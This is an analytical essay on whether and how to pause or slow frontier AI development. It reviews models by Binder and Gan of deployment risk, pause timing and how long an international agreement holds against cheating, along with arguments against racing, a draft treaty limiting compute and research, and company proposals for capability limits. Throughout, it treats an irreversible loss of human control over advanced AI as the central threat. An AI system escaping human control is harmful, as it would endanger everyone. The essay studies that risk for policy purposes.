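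Critics doubted an earlier version, in which higher consumption drives the risk. According to a forum *Summary* of his paper, Thorstad objects that the most worrying risks probably come from new technology rather than consumption, so being willing to consume less might not reduce them. A commenter on the 2019 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, adds that countries, however rich they become, may fund dangerous technology because they fear their rivals. Both objections fit AI well, since the companies building it are among the richest in the world and have not slowed down as they have grown.

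A defender could still argue that advanced AI would end other dangers, such as nuclear war, but the strength of this argument depends on how large those dangers are. Growiec and Prettner think humanity would last at least a few hundred thousand years on average if natural disasters were the only threat, and that nuclear and biological weapons shorten this by a factor of perhaps 10 to 100. Even then, people would have thousands of years in which to make AI safer. Someone who thinks a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic is likely to kill everyone this century has a much better reason to develop AI quickly.

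The danger from AI itself may not shrink when people develop it faster. In Häggström's example, every new model carries a 2% risk, so 35 releases are equally dangerous whether they take five years or fifty. A faster pace also leaves less time between releases for safety work that might reduce that risk.

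## What delay would cost, and whether rivals change the answer

Slowing AI research is worthwhile only if people use the extra time to reduce the danger and can still go ahead afterwards. But during that time, some people will die whom better AI might have saved.

Even if advanced AI prevented every death from the day it arrived, a year's delay would save lives overall if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points. If the AI prevented only one death in a hundred, a cut of less than 0.01 points would be enough. The smaller figure is more realistic for a short pause, because new drugs would still need years of trials and people could keep using existing models.

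*But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that nobody seems to have asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure.

### When waiting has value

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compares the risk of deploying an AI system, which falls over time, with the risk of extinction from other causes. Suppose deployment risk falls by 10% each year, and other causes carry a 0.1% chance of extinction a year. If deployment risk is 20%, waiting another year cuts it by two percentage points and adds only about a tenth of a point of risk from other causes. Waiting would stop reducing the total risk once deployment risk fell to about 1%, after roughly 28 years.

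People who care only about their own survival would deploy sooner. Someone with a 1% chance of dying each year would do best to deploy at a risk of about 9%. Binder concludes that self-interested people will accept more risk than is best for humanity, which is worrying if a few executives decide when to deploy.

### Pausing while computing power grows

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, finds a case in which a pause has some benefit even if safety research achieves nothing. Gan models one laboratory's progress from the first AI that can fully automate software engineering to one that beats top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of control. Both figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

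In the model, keeping a capable system in use adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk with each gain in ability. A pause stops the risk from training but not the risk from the existing system.

Suppose the laboratory pauses for 12 months at the start and learns nothing. Its computing power doubles every six months, so it resumes with four times as much, and research goes twice as fast as it would have at the start. It therefore spends less time with each of the dangerous later systems. By Gan's formula, it finishes only about five months late.

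Gan adds up the danger to get a total, H, and calculates the probability of catastrophe as 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.386 and the probability is 75%. The pause adds 0.028 to H while the laboratory waits and removes 0.201 afterwards, so H falls to 1.213 and the probability to 70%. If the same pause begins after month 12.8, it raises the total risk because the system already in use is so dangerous.

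This benefit depends on the assumption that a given gain in ability is no more dangerous when it happens quickly. Many people fear that it is more dangerous, because laboratories would use their accumulated chips to make a sudden leap that nobody was ready for. Gan acknowledges the problem, and a gain of five points is too fragile to justify a pause.

A steady slowdown does worse than an early pause if safety research is useless. When the laboratory cuts capability research from half its computing power to 7.7%, the risk rises by 5.4 points, because the laboratory spends longer with every system, including the most dangerous ones.

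The risk falls much further, from 75% to 15%, if the laboratory spends the 12 months on useful safety research and then resumes at its original pace. But Gan set the productivity of safety research in the model to match another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, that strict outside assessment of risk would cut the 75% to about 40%. The 15% therefore depends on that judgment, and nobody has measured whether it is right.

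Gan also tests when to pause. Bostrom advised moving fast and pausing late. If the productivity of safety research triples as the systems improve, and half of what researchers learn early becomes obsolete, the best pause starts in month 9 and leaves a 27% risk. Pausing at the start leaves a 30% risk, so even under conditions that suit Bostrom's advice, it adds only three percentage points.

Governments might want to promise that the monthly risk will stay below a ceiling and that development will never fall more than a year behind schedule, so that a rival cannot catch up. Without safety work, the final system in Gan's scenario would carry 57 times the risk the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the risk almost six times. Even if the laboratory devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 of the 30 months available.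 If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, governments could not keep both promises under any plan.

Gan works out one plan that succeeds if the research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The laboratory spends a year entirely on safety, then develops at the original pace and puts all its spare computing power into more safety work. At 69%, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, but customers get no service for 30 months. If the research is as productive as assumed, seven and a half months of safety work would be enough to keep both promises, and customers would lose only about 4% of the value of five years' service.

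All of this assumes that the laboratory follows the rules and that the danger ends when the final system arrives. It also leaves out how rivals would behave.

### What one laboratory can claim

Many people in AI companies argue that if they stopped, somebody else would do the same work. If this claim, known as replaceability, is true, it reduces both the harm and the benefit that a company's work adds. Suppose a company's rivals would reach its results one month later. Its work then gives the world one month less to prepare and brings any cures one month sooner. A company that uses its rivals to excuse the danger therefore can't also take full credit for a cure for cancer.

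A company can avoid this problem if it would do the work better than whoever replaced it. Suppose a careful company has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it wins the race, and its careless rivals have a 20% chance if one of them wins. If the careful company joins and has a 30% chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20% to 17%. But if its entry makes everyone hurry and adds four percentage points to each company's risk, the overall risk rises to 21%. The case for joining therefore depends on how much the extra competition speeds up the others.

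The careful company must also stay careful once it is ahead. *We May Only Get One Chance To Stop AI* (Quoth the Raven, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, when he left Anthropic, said its safety efforts were sincere but that competition made meaningful restraint difficult without wider coordination. One former employee's opinion does not settle the matter, but he had watched from inside as the company tried to stay careful. The best open-weight model is also only about three months behind the best public ones, which leaves a leader little time for caution.

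### Whether a country should race

Governments have a similar argument for racing, that a hostile country might otherwise build AGI first and use it to dominate them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply that racing is usually bad even for the country that wins. They first set out the choice as supporters of racing see it, then revise the scores. These are the results for one country, with higher numbers better:

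| What the country does | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back, in both versions | 3 | 0 |
| Races, as supporters see it | 4 | 2 |
| Races, as revised | 3 | 1 |

They lower the score for a race between both countries because alignment would remove only one of several dangers. A country that feared losing might start a war, for example, or the winner might misuse its system. Racing also weakens safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each system. Tests that reveal a danger also do little good if the country refuses to stop.

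They lower the score for racing alone because a lead may not last. The rival could steal the system or sabotage the data centre, and the winner might lose control of its own AI before it could dominate anyone.

The revised numbers don't quite establish Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's conclusion, because racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. The argument therefore also depends on their claim that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. Suppose the rival has an 80% chance of racing if the country races and a 30% chance if it does not. Treating the scores as exact, racing is worth 1.4 on average and holding back 2.1. But if the chance is 80% either way, holding back is worth only 0.6. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race regardless.

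They thought in 2025 that no such rival existed. Governments were investing fairly little in frontier AI, many companies were publishing their models, and a review of the public evidence had found no sign that China was racing to AGI. That evidence is now more than a year old, so a government would need to recheck it before relying on it.

A country could also threaten to sabotage any rival that tried to build superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain some time, but they worry that someone might bomb a data centre by mistake and start a nuclear war. They are more hopeful about agreements that each side can verify.

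### How long an agreement could last

*Open Thread 427*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, complains that the debate about pausing AI keeps returning to the false claim that a pause must be unilateral. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) compares pauses by one of two countries with pauses by both.

In this model, a leading country is six months ahead of its rival. If the leader pauses, the rival needs 12 months to catch up, because it gets most of its early progress from the leader's ideas and has less to copy as the gap closes. When both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. A 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers it to 29%. If both pause, it falls to 27% with a 12-month pause, 7% with 24 months and 2.3% with 36.

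These low figures assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. If the rival's programme stays dangerous until it also finishes, a two-year pause by both countries still leaves a 79% risk. Most of the apparent safety comes from this assumption, and Gan offers no independent evidence for it.

A rule that binds only one country can also backfire. A cap on monthly risk lowers the danger posed by the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%, but raises the danger to the world from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader most near the end, when the rival can catch up and both have very dangerous systems.

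Even if both countries obey an agreement to stop developing stronger AI, it becomes harder to maintain. Their computing power keeps growing, so a country that cheats later can move faster. A rival that cheated at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, compared with 8.6 months if it cheated after one year and 5.7 months if it cheated after two.

Gan calculates when a country would gain by cheating on a pause. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if they race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but if the other side discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. If p is the chance of discovery in time, cheating yields 3.2 − 2.2p on average, so complying is at least as good when p is 32% or more.

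As the time for discovering a cheat shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep that chance at 32%, which costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement, so neither will pay more than that for inspections. In the main example, the cost reaches this limit when a rival could catch up in 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Other assumptions move the date:

| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement holds |
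|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| A country needs two months to restart after discovering a cheat | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The rivals are evenly matched, and a year's progress is decisive | 12.4 |
| Both countries also do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |

Gan invented the payoffs, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. In the same scenario, a rival that cheated and overtook the leader would still finish later, because the leader would resume with more computing power. Cheating therefore benefits the rival only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. If countries care mainly about who finishes first, an agreement could last longer.

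If the countries instead believed a race carried the scenario's full 80% risk, the leader would at first prefer to keep waiting even after discovering that a rival had cheated. Its threat to restart would not be believable until safety research had made a race less deadly, and the agreement would hold only from about month 6 to month 10.

A country can keep the same visible lead and still have less time to respond. This is a serious problem for Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. An agreement that long would probably have to limit the growth of computing power as well as its use.

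### A treaty that would also limit research

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that comes close to doing this. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The United States and China would lead the agreement and press other countries to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that somebody else would catch up in a couple of years if only those two countries stopped.

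The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and could do smaller ones freely. The limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many calculations as the treaty would allow. People could keep using existing models, but anyone with more than 16 advanced H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

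The treaty would also ban research that makes general AI more capable, because better methods would undermine its limit on computing power, just as they would undermine Aguirre's cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since given them some support. He writes in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better methods have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in what models can do.

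Governments would enforce the ban through intelligence services, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Their proposal would exempt safe AI for particular uses, such as self-driving cars.

That exemption would be hard to apply to research. The transformer, the network design behind today's frontier models, appeared in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages. According to the treaty's drafters, it reduced the calculations needed for a given level of ability about sevenfold. An exemption for translation research would have allowed this work, but a ban on every method that might help general AI would have stopped much useful work on narrow systems.

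Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They also accept that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the United States' lead, risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors, and creating powers that governments could abuse. They consider these drawbacks less serious than a 10% chance of extinction, and they think a few people in control of superintelligence would threaten freedom more than inspectors would.

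They wrote in 2025 that no government had the political will for such a treaty, so they proposed starting with smaller steps that build trust. Public opinion may be changing. The forum post *So where's this AI thing going* cites Coxon's warning and a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as signs that people can now discuss these dangers more openly.

### Limits that companies have proposed

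Some company leaders also want to slow down, though none has proposed anything as strict as the treaty. Pachocki called for a slowdown in September 2026. In an essay the same month, Dario Amodei argued that slower progress could allow an extra year or two for alignment research and testing, as Gan recounts. The AI Futures Project had listed more specific options in August. One would require companies to devote at least 25% of their computing power to published safety research and 70% to customers. Another would have outside assessors ensure that no company ran more than a 1% existential risk in any month.

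On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Companies could raise each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

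Their suggested yardstick, which came from Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, the same as in a choice among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

Four days later Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but criticised the measure. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily manipulate it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks.

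Any such limit would apply to Anthropic, so Kaplan is not a neutral judge, but the objection is strong. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at planning and acting on its own without improving its predictions of text, and these are the abilities most likely to lead to a loss of control. A limit on perplexity alone could slow safer progress while encouraging this more dangerous kind. Companies could reduce this problem by also measuring how well models carry out long tasks, but they would have to agree on which tasks to use.

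### Whether a pause would ever end

A pause preserves the option of building advanced AI only if people can later resume. In the forum post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that they probably could not, because progress in AI depends on cheaper computing and growing investment. Investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets, so a pause would frighten investors away and be very hard to reverse. Reversing the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, wolajacy writes that "if no one builds it, everyone dies," and considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk.

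Grace, writing in November 2026, disagrees and thinks that people would not forget such a valuable technology. History mostly supports this. Investors and governments lost interest in AI in the 1970s and again around 1990, and came back both times. Those slumps followed disappointing results, whereas a pause now would interrupt a technology that already has more than a billion users. wolajacy also accepts that computing would keep getting cheaper. If its price halved every two years, the same money would buy a hundred times as much after about 13 years. A collapse in investment is therefore unlikely to delay AI permanently. It could still cause a long delay, and if AI's medical promise is real, many people would die who could have been saved.

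The slump that wolajacy fears would also make an agreement easier to keep. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during a pause. If it doubled only every two years, then under Gan's formula for evenly matched rivals, a long enough agreement would last about 41 months instead of 12. The leap in ability after the pause would probably be smaller too.

A pause is more likely to become permanent for political reasons. Before lifting their proposed treaty, Scher and colleagues might require years of success solving alignment problems, broad agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse and a globally supervised development project. They expect this could take decades. Each condition is sensible, but an official who wanted to keep the ban could always say that one of them had not been met. Officials would have a reason to do this, because voters would blame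 them for a disaster after the ban ended, but few would notice the cures it had prevented.

A fixed end date would prevent this, but it would commit governments to resuming on a day they had chosen before knowing how the safety research would go. They could instead agree that the pause lapses unless both sides renew it every year or two. Anyone who wanted to extend the pause would then have to show what the last period had achieved, and the two countries could tighten inspections as their computing power grew.
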